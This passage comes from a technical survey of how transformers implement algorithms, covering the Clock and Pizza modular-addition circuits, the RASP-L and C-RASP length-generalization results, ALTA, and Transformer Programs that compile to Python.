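| Pick the next reply in the list | Count how often the template has matched and take the remainder | Find its own last reply from the list and take the one after it |
| Decide whether the queue holds anything | Simulate a counter that goes up and down | Count its own earlier replies that used the queue |

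They then trained networks with eight layers of twelve heads on generated conversations, in which random letters stood in for words. The networks quickly learned to choose the right reply but took longer to fill it in correctly, and they made more errors when a reply had to copy more words. When no template matched, the networks always recognised this if the queue had never held anything, but they made mistakes if it had been filled and then emptied.

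When the user's sentence repeats itself, induction can copy the wrong letter, while computing the position works on any text. Friedman and colleagues trained networks on data with different amounts of repetition. The network that had seen the least repetition did well on similar data but much worse on repetitive data, as induction would. Its attention scores also fit induction, because once at least three letters matched, it scored positions with matching text above the position it should have copied from. One network, trained on a moderate amount of repetition, preferred the correct position even for the longest matches tested, and it also generalised best. The training data thus influenced which of the two correct-looking programs the network came close to.

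For the two memory subtasks, they changed one of the chatbot's earlier replies, left the user's sentences alone, and checked a later reply. This edit would not affect a network that only counted template matches, but a network that used its own earlier replies would move one step along the list or go back to an earlier item in the queue. The networks mostly changed their answers as mechanism B requires.

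This is good evidence against pure counting, since the user's input was the same in both versions. It doesn't show which heads find the earlier reply or whether they do it as the construction does, because Friedman and colleagues changed the text and not the network's internal values. They also point out that their list of mechanisms is not exhaustive. A network could read its own replies by a third method and give the same results.

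### Modular addition, where nobody had written the program first

Researchers found the mechanism for modular addition by analyzing the trained network, whereas in the earlier examples they had candidate mechanisms before examining the network. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a prime $P$, so with $P=113$, 100 + 20 gives 7.

The obvious RASP program fetches both numbers to the last position and applies one elementwise operation, `(a + b) % 113`. Its outputs match those of any correct network, but one function does all the arithmetic. Compiled as a lookup table with one hidden unit for each pair, that function would need 12,769 units. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a one-layer transformer with only 512. It was trained on 30 percent of the pairs and memorised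 them early, then after around 10,000 passes over the data began to answer nearly all the other pairs correctly.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, the number $a$ becomes the angle $\alpha = w_k a$ and $b$ becomes $\beta = w_k b$, and the embedding matrix stores the cosine and sine of each angle. The attention heads and the feed-forward layer then combine these values according to

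$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

and the matching identity for the sine. The last matrices give every candidate answer $c$ a score proportional to $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is the correct sum. With a single frequency, the runner-up would score 0.998 of the maximum. The network uses five frequencies, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each has different runners-up, so adding the five scores makes the right answer stand out.

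Besides the resemblance in the weights, the scores from this formula account for 95 percent of the variance in the network's scores, and using them in place of the network's own lowered the error. Removing the five frequencies left the network no better than guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. A program could express these simple steps, but nobody had listed sines of token values among the primitives for addition.

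A different list can also make a network look less orderly than it is. Networks trained to multiply instead of add seemed to use all frequencies at once, and earlier researchers took this as a sign of a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they used the wrong transform. For a prime modulus, every nonzero number is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. With modulus 7 and the fixed number 3, $2=3^2$ and $6=3^3$, so $2\cdot 6=3^5=5$. In the paper's analysis, arranging the numbers by exponent shows that the embedding has only a few frequencies and that the network's method reduces to the one for addition.

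### Clock and Pizza

Transformers trained on the same task can also learn different mechanisms. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which could only average the two numbers' embeddings. Both models placed the numbers on circles but combined them differently.

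On a clock face, 10 + 3 is a turn of 300° followed by a turn of 90°, which ends at 30°, or 1 o'clock. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Clock. It requires multiplying a value from one number by a value from the other, which ordinary attention can do.

The other network instead uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. The pairs (2, 4) and (1, 5) both add up to 6, and their midpoints both lie towards 3 o'clock. The pair (8, 10) also gives 6 on a twelve-hour clock, and its midpoint lies towards 9 o'clock, on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the points nearest to that line form two opposite slices, which is why the method is called Pizza. The method fails if the two numbers are opposite each other, such as 0 and 6, because their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line.

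In the Clock, the score of the correct answer doesn't depend on the difference between $a$ and $b$, while in the Pizza it contains the extra factor $|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|$, which is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. Zhong and colleagues measured this dependence on a scale where higher values mean less dependence and values below 0.4 are typical of the Pizza. The value was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. For the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained more than 99 percent of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75 percent.

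The two networks also behaved differently when Zhong and colleagues cut their embeddings down to a single circle. The constant-attention network answered 32.8 percent of the pairs correctly, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between the two numbers, as expected if it uses the Pizza method. With three circles, its accuracy rose to 91.4 percent, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another. The ordinary network reached 100 percent with three circles. Between these two extremes, changing the width or the strength of attention could abruptly switch a network from one method to the other, and some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel.

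Some researchers dispute that these are two algorithms. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied the group of neurons that belongs to each circle instead of single neurons. They compared hundreds of circuits and concluded that networks with constant and with trainable attention implement the same algorithm with equivalent representations. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) similarly argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from several of its remainders. Researchers on the two sides are partly answering different questions. The networks do much the same thing at the level of circles and frequencies, but predicting which sums will go wrong when only one circle is left still requires knowing whether the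 network takes midpoints.

### When two networks run the same program

To settle such disputes, we need a definition of "the same program". Comparing two interpretations directly doesn't work, because one network can have several valid interpretations and one interpretation can fit many networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes comparing the networks that fit each interpretation. Sun and Toneva call a network an implementation of an interpretation if the interpretation correctly describes how the network's variables depend on one another. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. Their tool for comparing networks worked on variants of known RASP programs.

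How strict this requirement is depends on how detailed the interpretations are. If the interpretation of a sorting network is just "it outputs the sorted list", every network that sorts correctly is an implementation, and bucket sort is equivalent to counting smaller tokens. If an interpretation lists every weight, it has only one implementation, so no two different networks are equivalent. Sun and Toneva measure an interpretation's level of detail by the largest distance between any two of its implementations, which they call its interpretive compression, $\kappa$. The Clock and the Pizza could be equivalent if the interpretation is "place the numbers on circles, combine them, read off the sum", but different if it also specifies how to combine them.

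In practice, nobody can list all implementations, so Sun and Toneva compare the networks' internal vectors by how well a linear map turns one network's vectors into the other's. They prove that this limits how far apart the interpretations can be:

$$d_{\text{interp}}\le \kappa_1+\kappa_2+d_{\text{repr}}+\text{error terms}$$

Here $d_{\text{interp}}$ is the distance between the two sets of implementations, and $d_{\text{repr}}$ is the mismatch between the internal vectors. Similar vectors therefore guarantee similar programs only if the interpretations are detailed enough for both $\kappa$'s to be small. Conversely, a second bound implies that if the vectors differ by a lot, the interpretations must too, unless small changes in the network can cause large changes in its vectors.

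The same score can compare two tasks within one network. Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 identifies a word's part of speech with how it predicts the next word. The score was 0.48 out of 1 over all words. It was clearly higher when the next token was a full stop, a question mark or a closing bracket, which depend mostly on grammar, and no different for articles and prepositions. These results fit their expectation, but they chose the token groups by intuition.

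Researchers can't tell from a match what the shared program is, as Sun and Toneva acknowledge. But if one of the two networks comes from a known program, the score could test whether the other network implements that program. For example, one could generate many variants of a compiled bucket sort and check whether a trained one-layer sorting network is distinguishable from them. Sun and Toneva have not run this test on an ordinary network.

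## Predicting which programs training will find

Researchers can compare a network with a program only after training the network. Predicting which programs gradient descent is likely to find would be more useful. The fact that a transformer can express a program does not mean that training is likely to find it, because a network that takes a shortcut can have the same training error as one that runs the program.

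If we don't look inside the network, the main sign that training found a general procedure is length generalization, which means correct behaviour on inputs longer than any in training. The reversal program works on words of any length. There is no reason to expect a network that memorized its examples, or that relies on a regularity of short inputs, to be right on longer ones.

A transformer can in principle pass such a test because it applies the same weights at every length. A head that averages over 20 positions can also average over 200. Position information makes the test difficult, because a network usually learns a separate vector for each position.

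### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou and colleagues conjecture that a GPT-style transformer, trained until it is nearly perfect on inputs like those in training, will probably generalize in length if three conditions hold:

- A single setting of the weights can solve the task at every length.
- This solution can be written as a short program in RASP-L, their restricted dialect of RASP.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

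The conjecture is based on a toy model in which a transformer learns the shortest RASP-L program that fits its training data. Zhou and colleagues find this mechanism plausible but do not claim that training actually works this way. The conjecture predicts behaviour, and they leave open whether the trained weights resemble compiled ones.

Copying a string with repeated tokens shows why RASP-L forbids arithmetic on positions. To copy $n$ tokens, the program has to look back $n+1$ places at every step, which is 21 places for 20 tokens and 51 for 50. Training on strings of up to 20 tokens does not determine how the network will match positions 51 apart. Stepping to the previous position avoids this problem because the distance is one at every length.

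The network might also fail because it never used the later position vectors in training. Zhou and colleagues ruled this out by filling the context with several independent examples and shifting them by a random amount, so that training used every position vector.

### Seven tasks

Researchers found short RASP-L programs for four tasks and none for three others. An answer counted as correct only if every output token was right.

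| Task | Example | Short program found | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | 2 5 > 2 3 4 5 | Yes | Trained on lengths up to 60: nearly perfect up to 150 |
| Find the most frequent token (mode) | a b b c b a c b > b | Yes | Trained up to 10: median accuracy of 50 percent at 60 |
| Copy, all tokens different | a c d b > a c d b | Yes | Trained up to 40: perfect at 50 |
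| Sort | 4 12 3 7 > 3 4 7 12 | Yes | Trained up to 35 or more: strong at 50 |
| Copy, only two different tokens | a b b a > a b b a | No | Fails |
| Addition | 54 + 37 > 91 | No | At chance from 5 tokens beyond the training length |
| Parity | 0 0 1 1 0 > even | No | At chance from 5 tokens beyond the training length |

To find the mode, the program counts how many times the token at each position has appeared so far. For "a b b c b" the counts are 1, 1, 2, 1, 3. The program then finds the position with the highest count and outputs the token there, "b".

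On the counting task, generalization also depended on the lengths of the training sequences. The networks that generalized were trained on sequences of every length from 1 to the maximum. When all the training sequences had the same length, no network generalized.

Seven tasks are a small sample, and "no short program" means that Zhou and colleagues could not write one, though they did not prove that none exists. The conjecture would be more convincing if it also predicted the effect of changing a task, which they tested on addition and parity.

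### Index hints and scratchpads

Addition is hard in RASP-L for two reasons. To line up the digits of the two numbers, a program has to find the middle of the prompt, which takes index arithmetic. And carries move from right to left, while the network writes the answer from left to right.

Index hints solve the first problem. They are labels in front of the digits, with the same label for the same place in both numbers. Writing the answer backwards solves the second. The example 54 + 37 becomes

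```
a 5 b 4 + a 3 b 7 > b 1 a 9
```

After writing the label "b", the network looks up the two digits that follow "b" in the prompt, 4 and 7. They add up to 11, so it writes 1. For "a" it finds 5 and 3, which add up to 8, and it must check for a carry. The previous pair added up to more than 9, so there is a carry and the network writes 9. If the previous pair had added up to exactly 9, the network could look at the digit it wrote for that pair. A 0 there would mean that a carry came in and was passed on. The network therefore never has to look more than one digit back for the carry.

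With the hints, addition generalized on random numbers whether the answer was written forwards or backwards. But random numbers rarely produce long chains of carries, so Zhou and colleagues also tested sums like 381 + 619 = 1000, where the carry passes through every digit. On 50-digit sums like these, most networks that wrote the answer backwards had perfect accuracy once the training length exceeded 40, while those that wrote it forwards failed. The forward order also has a RASP-L program, but it is much longer.

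The third condition of the conjecture suggests that more varied data could help here. When Zhou and colleagues sampled the length of the carry chain evenly, so that long chains were common in training, forward addition also generalized to the hard sums.

For parity, the rewriting adds a scratchpad, which is space for the network to write intermediate results before the answer. On the input 00110, the network produces the part after ">":

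```
a 0 b 0 c 1 d 1 e 0 > + c - d +
```

In the scratchpad, "+" stands for even and "-" for odd. The network copies the label of each 1 and switches the sign, so "c" is followed by "-" and "d" by "+". The last sign is the answer. Without the scratchpad, a transformer would have to do all the switches in a fixed number of layers, but the scratchpad keeps the result so far in the text, so each new token needs only one step. All the networks trained on lengths of up to 40 were perfect at length 50.

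Not every scratchpad helps. When Zhou and colleagues had the network write the sum of the digits modulo 10 before giving the parity, it showed no significant length generalization. On the mode task, a scratchpad made the results worse and the network learned more slowly. In both cases, the program for writing the scratchpad is harder than it looks to a person. These failures support the conjecture over the rule that any extra steps help.

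Another experiment supports the toy model. A transformer learned to decide whether 20 bits were all 1 from examples in which the last five bits were always 1. It was right on every test input with a 0 among the last five bits, as the shortest RASP-L program would be, because that program searches all the bits for a 0. If the transformer had learned the simplest function in the sense of the lowest-degree polynomial, it would have ignored the last five bits.

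On the tasks Zhou and colleagues tried, length generalization was worse with rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys and is used in current language models. This limits how far the conjecture applies.

### C-RASP and an idealized learner

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, replaced RASP-L with a dialect that is precise enough for proofs. They use C-RASP, the counting dialect, with two kinds of position information. A program may test the index modulo a fixed number (periodic), and it may refer to positions within a fixed distance (local). The following program, in simplified notation, checks whether a string contains "ab":

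```
prev_a  = count(one position back, holds "a")
ab_here = (token is "b") and (prev_a >= 1)
total   = count(all positions so far, ab_here)
accept  = (total >= 1)
```

On "baab", `prev_a` is 0, 0, 1, 1, so `ab_here` is true only at the last position and the program accepts.

The theorem concerns an idealized learner, not gradient descent. For each number $n$, the learner considers transformers that can read up to $n$ tokens. It keeps those that are right on every input of length up to $n/2$ and picks one whose penalty is almost as low as possible. The penalty grows with the number of layers and heads, the precision and the size of the weights. It also discourages attention between distant positions, which short inputs never contain together. Huang, Yang and colleagues ask whether the chosen transformer is also right at lengths up to $n$.

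They prove that the learner generalizes for every sufficiently large $n$, with a penalty that stays bounded, if and only if a "Limit Transformer" computes the function. A Limit Transformer is a mathematical object that accepts inputs of unlimited length and uses position only in the periodic and local ways. Every C-RASP program of this kind has an equivalent Limit Transformer, so the learner will eventually generalize on any task with such a program.

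The proof relies on the bounded penalty, which leaves only finitely many algorithms. Each incorrect one gives a wrong answer on some input. Once the training lengths cover the longest of these inputs, only correct algorithms are left.

Huang, Yang and colleagues show that some tasks have no Limit Transformer by imagining that Alice has the first half of the input and Bob the second. They prove that if each half has length $N$, Alice needs to send Bob at most $C\log N$ bits, for a constant $C$, for him to compute everything the Limit Transformer does on his half. Roughly, Bob only needs totals from Alice's half for a fixed number of groups of positions, and a total up to $N$ takes about $\log N$ bits. But to copy 1,000 random binary digits, Bob needs all 1,000 bits, and $\log_2 1000$ is only about 10. For long enough strings, $C\log N$ bits are too few, so no Limit Transformer can copy arbitrary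 strings. Adding numbers of arbitrary length is impossible for the same reason.

Parity passes this test because Alice could send a single bit. Huang, Yang and colleagues therefore use a separate proof that C-RASP cannot express parity, even with periodic and local positions. This result is weaker than a proof that no Limit Transformer computes parity, since they show that every C-RASP program has a Limit Transformer but not the reverse.

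The evidence that ordinary training succeeds on tasks with a Limit Transformer and fails on tasks without one comes from experiments, not from the theorem. Huang, Yang and colleagues trained transformers with AdamW, a common version of gradient descent, on inputs of length up to 50 and tested them up to length 150. On eight algorithmic tasks, the networks generalized where there was a C-RASP program and failed elsewhere. The same was true of 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognize. The networks generalized on the 13 languages for which the researchers found a program and failed on the four for which they proved that none exists.

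One of the four is the set of strings of a, b and e whose last letter other than e is b. A two-state machine recognizes it, which shows that C-RASP captures something other than ordinary simplicity. Standard complexity measures for regular languages predicted the results much less well.

A small weakness of the design is that Huang, Yang and colleagues chose training settings that worked at lengths below 100, so only the results for lengths 101 to 150 are a clean test. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) found the same pattern with regular languages at greater lengths, training on strings up to 200 and testing up to 500. Accuracy stayed high on languages in C-RASP but fell on the others as the strings got longer. According to *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), transformers can in principle express all the tasks that Huang, Yang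 and colleagues considered, so expressibility alone could not have predicted these differences.

The idealized learner still differs from gradient descent because it is given every input up to a certain length, fits them all perfectly, and minimizes a penalty that nobody uses in training. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026) describes an extension, C*-RASP, whose guarantee also depends on an idealized learner.

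### How long the training inputs must be

A guarantee for "sufficiently large" lengths would be of little use if those lengths were in the billions. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) looked for a formula for the required length. Their learner is given all binary strings up to some length, with the correct answers, and returns the simplest description that fits.

Suppose a learner chooses the finite-state machine with the fewest states that fits its training data. To learn a task that needs $c$ states, it requires strings of length up to $2c-2$. Parity needs two states, so this learner can identify it from all strings of length up to 2. A transformer can train on strings ten times as long and still not generalize. How quickly a learner generalizes therefore depends heavily on how simplicity is measured, and the number of states is the wrong measure for a transformer.

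Chen and colleagues bound the required input length for two subclasses of C-RASP. It is of order $T^2$ for one-layer programs whose numbers have precision $T$, and at most $T^{O(K)}$ for two-layer programs with $K$ heads. They also prove that a computable bound exists only if some procedure can always decide whether two descriptions compute the same function. No such procedure exists for context-free grammars, the rules that define nested structures such as matched brackets, so they have no computable bound.

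*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) reports that full C-RASP has no computable bound either, and that the bound for a version with finite precision is exponential. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves a similar exponential bound for low-precision transformers with any number of layers. Such lengths are far beyond what anyone trains on, yet the networks in the experiments above generalized after training on inputs of length 50. The theorems explain which tasks should generalize eventually, but not why training on such short inputs is enough.

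Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, studied Limit Transformers directly. They asked how large $N$ must be so that two of them that agree on all inputs of length up to $N$ nearly agree on every input. For one layer and finite precision, it is enough if $N$ is a fixed multiple of the larger of two terms:

$$2^{p/\gamma}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta^7\left(\frac{\tau\,L\,|\Sigma|^3}{\varepsilon}\right)^2$$

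Here $p$ is the precision in bits, $L$ measures the size of the weights, $\Delta$ is the period of the position information, $|\Sigma|$ is the alphabet size, $\tau$ is how far the local position information reaches, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The margin $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between a head's highest attention score and any lower one. In the second term, doubling the period multiplies the length by 128. The formula gives an upper limit on the length, and much shorter inputs may be enough.

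The first term comes from how attention behaves on long inputs. Limit Transformers multiply attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, so gaps between scores matter more as inputs grow. Beyond length $2^{p/\gamma}$, every weight except those of the highest-scoring positions rounds to zero, and the head averages evenly over those positions, like a select-aggregate pair in RASP. Izzo and colleagues found nearly this pattern in a trained one-layer network that had to average the tokens at every fifth position.

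The second term comes from replacing a long input with a short one. If a head averages over a string of 1,000 letters, 300 of which are "a", a string of ten letters with three a's gives the same average. The proof constructs a short string that keeps the relevant proportions for both networks, so if they agree on the short string, they must agree on the long one.

For two-layer networks, Izzo and colleagues prove a bound that can grow exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights, but they leave deeper networks open. In their experiments with one- and two-layer networks, the error at first rose with the test length and then levelled off. The level it reached was lower after training on longer inputs, and higher for tasks with a longer period or a larger alphabet. A network could therefore have a small, stable error on long inputs without having learned the task exactly.

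### Programs that ordinary training misses

A trained transformer may also lack a program because training tends to produce a different one. ALTA, a language and compiler by Shaw and colleagues, makes this easier to study because it has loops. It compiles a program into a transformer whose layers share the same weights, so each layer runs one pass of the loop. ALTA also writes the feed-forward layer as a list of rules instead of a table of all possible inputs. Checking whether a string is in a list of 100 words takes one rule per word, whereas a table would need an entry for every possible string.

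In the looped parity program, each position waits until its left neighbour has finished, then combines the neighbour's result with its own digit. For the input 1, 0, 1, the results after two layers are 1, 1, 0, and the final 0 is the answer. A string of $N$ digits takes $N-1$ layers. A different program counts all the ones with a single head, then uses the feed-forward layer to decide whether the count is odd. This program needs only one layer, but its feed-forward layer needs a rule for every possible count.

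Shaw and colleagues compared the programs by deleting every rule that the training data did not require. The looped program kept every rule it needed and still worked at any length. The counting program lost its rules for more than 20 ones, since no training string had more than 20 digits. A version of the looped program that refers to absolute positions failed on all strings longer than 20 digits, because the training data do not determine what to do at positions 21 and above.

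These reduced programs predict what a network can learn from a more detailed training signal. Shaw and colleagues ran each program on the training strings, recorded every variable's value before and after each step, and trained the feed-forward layers to reproduce these values. The networks generalized just as the reduced programs did, and only the one trained on values from the looped program with relative positions worked at every length.

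This remedy is not very general, because the attention heads still had compiled weights and the network had to learn only the rules. Weiss and colleagues had instead trained networks on a program's attention patterns and left the feed-forward layers free. Both methods need a researcher who already has the program, and in two of the three parity cases the detailed signal did not make the network generalize to all strings.

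With ordinary training on questions and answers, every transformer that Shaw and colleagues tried behaved like the reduced counting program. That program has more rules than the looped one (31 versus 7) but takes fewer layers. This does not refute the toy model of Zhou and colleagues, because RASP-L has no loops and cannot express the looped program in a single pass. But it does show that to predict which program training will find from how simple the programs are, we have to specify a measure of simplicity.

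SCAN, a test in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, gave the same result. The ALTA program solves it completely, even without the rules that the training data do not require, but can need up to 512 layers. Shaw and colleagues trained ordinary transformers with up to 256 encoder layers and 256 decoder layers. All of them generalized poorly, and adding layers did not help.

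### Networks that learn the training lengths

Some networks appear to learn the right operation along with an unwanted dependence on input length. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, trained one-layer, one-head transformers on strings of a's and b's. The tasks were copying the string, swapping a's and b's, and reversing the string. The inputs were either all 21 to 30 letters long or all 31 to 40.

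The networks were perfect or nearly perfect within the training range, but their error rates were close to 100 percent on any longer strings. For copying and swapping, though, their output on these longer strings was usually correct until it stopped too early. On strings shorter than the training range, the networks that specialized in one of these two tasks were often right.

Zavoral and colleagues conclude that the networks know the operation but are "unwilling" to continue. A plainer description is that the networks learned when to stop from the training lengths. It is also unclear whether they could have continued correctly. If the first 40 letters of the output are correct, that shows the network can find the 40th letter of the input, but does not show that it can find the 41st. Zavoral and colleagues suggest testing this by blocking the stop token, but did not run the test.

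In a variant of the tasks, the network had to pad its output with extra symbols to a total of 70 tokens. The results in training were 31 to 40 letters long, so they needed 30 to 39 extra symbols. An input of 10 letters would need 60, and the network often stopped well before that. It could not match both the total length and the amount of padding from training, and the amount of padding had more influence.

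The reversing networks did not generalize even to shorter strings, and the beginnings of their longer answers were wrong. Zavoral and colleagues used one layer, but the RASP program for reversal needs two, so their result is weak evidence about whether training could have found that program.

The RASP-L conjecture would predict most of these failures. Strings with only two letters contain many repeats, and Zhou and colleagues found no short program for copying strings with repeats. The narrow range of training lengths also violates the conjecture's condition that the training data be varied.

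### Length tests as evidence for a program

A network that is right on inputs three times as long as those in training probably didn't memorize its examples. It could still be running any of several programs, because some programs, such as bucket sort and counting smaller tokens, produce the same outputs, and neither a length test nor any other comparison of outputs can distinguish them.

Length may also be the wrong thing to vary. The parity networks of Shaw and colleagues were often right on strings longer than those in training, as long as the strings had no more ones. Testing them only on long strings with few ones could wrongly suggest that they had learned parity in general. Forward addition has the same problem, because networks that added random 50-digit numbers failed when the carry had to travel through all 50 digits. A good test varies how many times the proposed program has to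 repeat a step, which depends on the number of ones in parity and the length of the carry chain in addition.

Failure also doesn't prove that the network lacks the program's main steps, since a single faulty step can spoil every long answer. Zhou and colleagues looked for such a step in the networks that had learned to count from one number to another. The program they had in mind writes the first number, then adds 1 to the latest number each time, and stops after the second number. In training, the networks had seen only consecutive numbers. Zhou and colleagues gave them a normal prompt followed by random numbers and checked which rules the networks still followed.

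The networks nearly always began with the right number and added 1 to the latest number, however random the text before it. They did so even on sequences longer than those in training. They were less reliable at stopping. Networks trained on short sequences often failed to stop after the final number in long tests, and some networks stopped too early, especially on long sequences. Networks trained on longer sequences did better.

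Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks learned the program. The evidence is good for the first two rules, because a network that had only learned what counting sequences look like should have been confused by random numbers. It is weaker for the stopping rule, because the networks that broke it must have used some other cue, perhaps sequence length. Like the edits to the chatbot's earlier replies, the experiment changed only the text, so finding the heads that apply the rules would require intervening inside the network or extracting a program from its weights.

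## Training a transformer that converts to code

To find out which rules an ordinary transformer applies, researchers have to infer them after training, from its outputs or its weights. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restricted the network before training instead, so that any solution gradient descent finds converts exactly into Python code. They call such a network a Transformer Program. (Friedman and Chen also worked on the later ELIZA study.)

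A Transformer Program composes known primitives largely by design. The researchers choose the primitives in advance, each head or feed-forward block carries out one of them, and the code lists every connection. Training only decides how the network combines the primitives, so the resulting program could be anything from a two-line algorithm to a thousand lines of special cases.

### Variables, gates and predicate tables

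As in a Tracr model, each variable in a Transformer Program has its own dimensions in the residual stream. Every categorical variable has the same number of possible values, $k$, and the network stores it as a one-hot code. At the start there are two variables, `tokens` and `positions`. A head does not add its result to existing dimensions but appends $k$ new ones. An attention-only network with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer therefore has a final width of

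$$(2 + L\times H)\times k$$

With two layers, one head per layer and $k=10$, there are $(2+2\times 1)\times 10=40$ dimensions. Dimensions 1 to 10 hold the token, 11 to 20 the position, 21 to 30 the first head's output, and 31 to 40 the second head's output.

A head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, each selected by a separate gate. A gate is a list with a 1 for the selected variable and a 0 for every other. In the network above, the second head can read `tokens`, `positions` or the first head's output, so a key gate of [0, 0, 1] makes it read the first head's output as its key.

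The head also has a $k \times k$ predicate table that maps each query value to the key value it matches. Each row contains a single 1. Suppose a head uses `positions` as both query and key. If row 3 has its 1 in column 2, position 3 reads from position 2. Filling in the other rows in the same way gives a head that copies the previous token.

A Transformer Program allows only one 1 in each row of the table, while Tracr allows several. A single categorical head therefore can't express "less than", which the handwritten sorting program needs. Friedman and colleagues tried allowing several 1s per row and got similar accuracy, but the programs were harder to understand.

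Finally, the head uses hard attention, which means it reads from exactly one position. If several positions match, it reads the nearest, and if none match, it reads the start token. Its output is therefore always one of the $k$ values rather than an average.

Friedman and colleagues trained the 40-dimensional network on sequences of alternating letters and numbers. Given "a1b2b2a", it had to output 1, the number that followed the earlier "a". The network got every test example right, and its two heads formed the induction program.

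### Counts, lookup tables and the final scores

A head that reads only one position can't count, so Transformer Programs also have numerical heads, which add up the numbers at all matching positions. At the start, the only number at each position is a 1, so the sum is the count of matching positions, the same as RASP's `selector_width`. Heads in later layers can add up the counts from earlier heads.

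A feed-forward block reads two variables and writes a new categorical one. With $k=8$, two categorical variables have only 64 combinations of values. The conversion to code runs the block on all 64 and records the results in a lookup table. Having so few combinations limits what a single elementwise operation can do. For example, a Transformer Program couldn't pack the whole input into one number, because no variable has enough values.

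The network computes its answer using a final matrix of real-valued weights. For every value of every variable, the matrix holds a score for each possible answer. At each position, the network adds up these scores and outputs the answer with the highest total. The output therefore depends on a sum over all the heads, even though each head follows a simple rule.

### Gradient descent on discrete choices

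Every gate and every row of a predicate table is a choice of one option from a list. The 40-dimensional network has 8 possible gate settings for its first head, 27 for its second, and $10^{10}$ possible predicate tables for each head, or about $2\times10^{22}$ combinations in total. That is too many to try one by one, and gradient descent can't search them directly because the choices are discrete.

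Friedman and colleagues therefore replace each choice with a weighted mixture during training. The network learns a score $z_i$ for each option $i$, and the option's weight is

$$y_i=\frac{\exp((z_i+g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((z_j+g_j)/\tau)}$$

Here $g_i$ is random noise drawn from the Gumbel distribution, and $\tau$ is the temperature. This method is called Gumbel-Softmax. The noise makes the network sometimes try options that don't currently have the highest score. Lower temperatures bring the mixture closer to a single choice. For example, if three variables have scores 2, 1 and 0 and we ignore the noise, their weights at $\tau=3$ are 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23, so the head reads a blend of all three. At $\tau=0.5$ the weights are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at $\tau=0.01$ the first variable has practically all the weight.

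The temperature fell from 3 to 0.01 during 250 passes through the data. After training, a fixed procedure sets each choice to its highest-scoring option and writes the network out as Python. Each predicate table becomes a function with "if" statements, and each feed-forward block becomes a lookup function. The procedure merges branches with the same result and drops code that can never run. The Python program behaves exactly like the discrete network, and a programmer can step through it in a standard debugger.

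### What the programs looked like in 2023

Friedman and colleagues used small versions of the tasks from the original RASP paper, with inputs of up to 8 tokens (16 for the bracket tasks). For each task, they trained networks of several sizes from five random starting points and kept the best. Accuracy is the share of correct output tokens. The table also lists the size of the handwritten RASP program and the length of the Python code.

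| Task | Accuracy (%) | Layers, heads per layer | Handwritten: layers, heads | Lines of Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 99.79 | 3, 8 | 2, 1 | 713 |
| Histogram | 100.0 | 1, 4 | 1, 1 | 160 |
| Double histogram | 98.40 | 3, 4 | 2, 2 | 423 |
| Sorting | 99.83 | 3, 8 | 2, 1 | 635 |
| Tokens by frequency | 75.69 | 3, 8 | 3, 2 | 666 |
| Dyck-1 | 99.30 | 3, 8 | 2, 1 | 892 |
| Dyck-2 | 99.09 | 3, 4 | 4, 2 | 733 |

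Five of the seven programs exceed 99 percent, but most use many more heads than the handwritten ones. The sizes suggest that training found different solutions, and reading the code confirms it for sorting. Friedman and colleagues examined a smaller sorting program with two layers of four heads, which was also more than 99 percent accurate and came to about 300 lines. One of its first-layer heads has this predicate:

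```
def predicate(position, token):
    if position in {0}:          return token == "3"
    if position in {1, 2}:       return token == "1"
    if position in {3, 4, 5, 6}: return token == "4"
    if position in {7}:          return token == "0"
```

If the input contains a 1, the final matrix raises the score of the answer 1 at positions 1 and 2. If it contains a 4, the matrix raises the score of 4 at positions 3 to 6. This rule of thumb relies on small numbers usually ending up early in a sorted list and large ones late, so it is sometimes wrong. For example, the sorted form of 0, 1, 0, 0 starts with two 0s, so other heads have to outweigh the bonus for 1. Elsewhere in the program, pairs of heads in different layers work together, but nothing in it resembles counting the smaller tokens and moving each token to its place.

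The double histogram program has a similar shortcut. A head correctly counts how often the current token occurs. If the count is greater than 1, the final matrix favours the answers 1 and 2. That is sensible for inputs of 8 tokens, where two symbols that each occur three times already take up six positions, but it would be a bad rule for inputs of 100 tokens.

Other parts of the programs are valid for any input. In the Dyck-2 program, a head copies the previous bracket, a lookup table checks whether the two brackets form "(}" or "{)", and a head in the next layer passes the result on to later positions. Either pair always makes a string illegal, but this rule catches only one kind of mistake.

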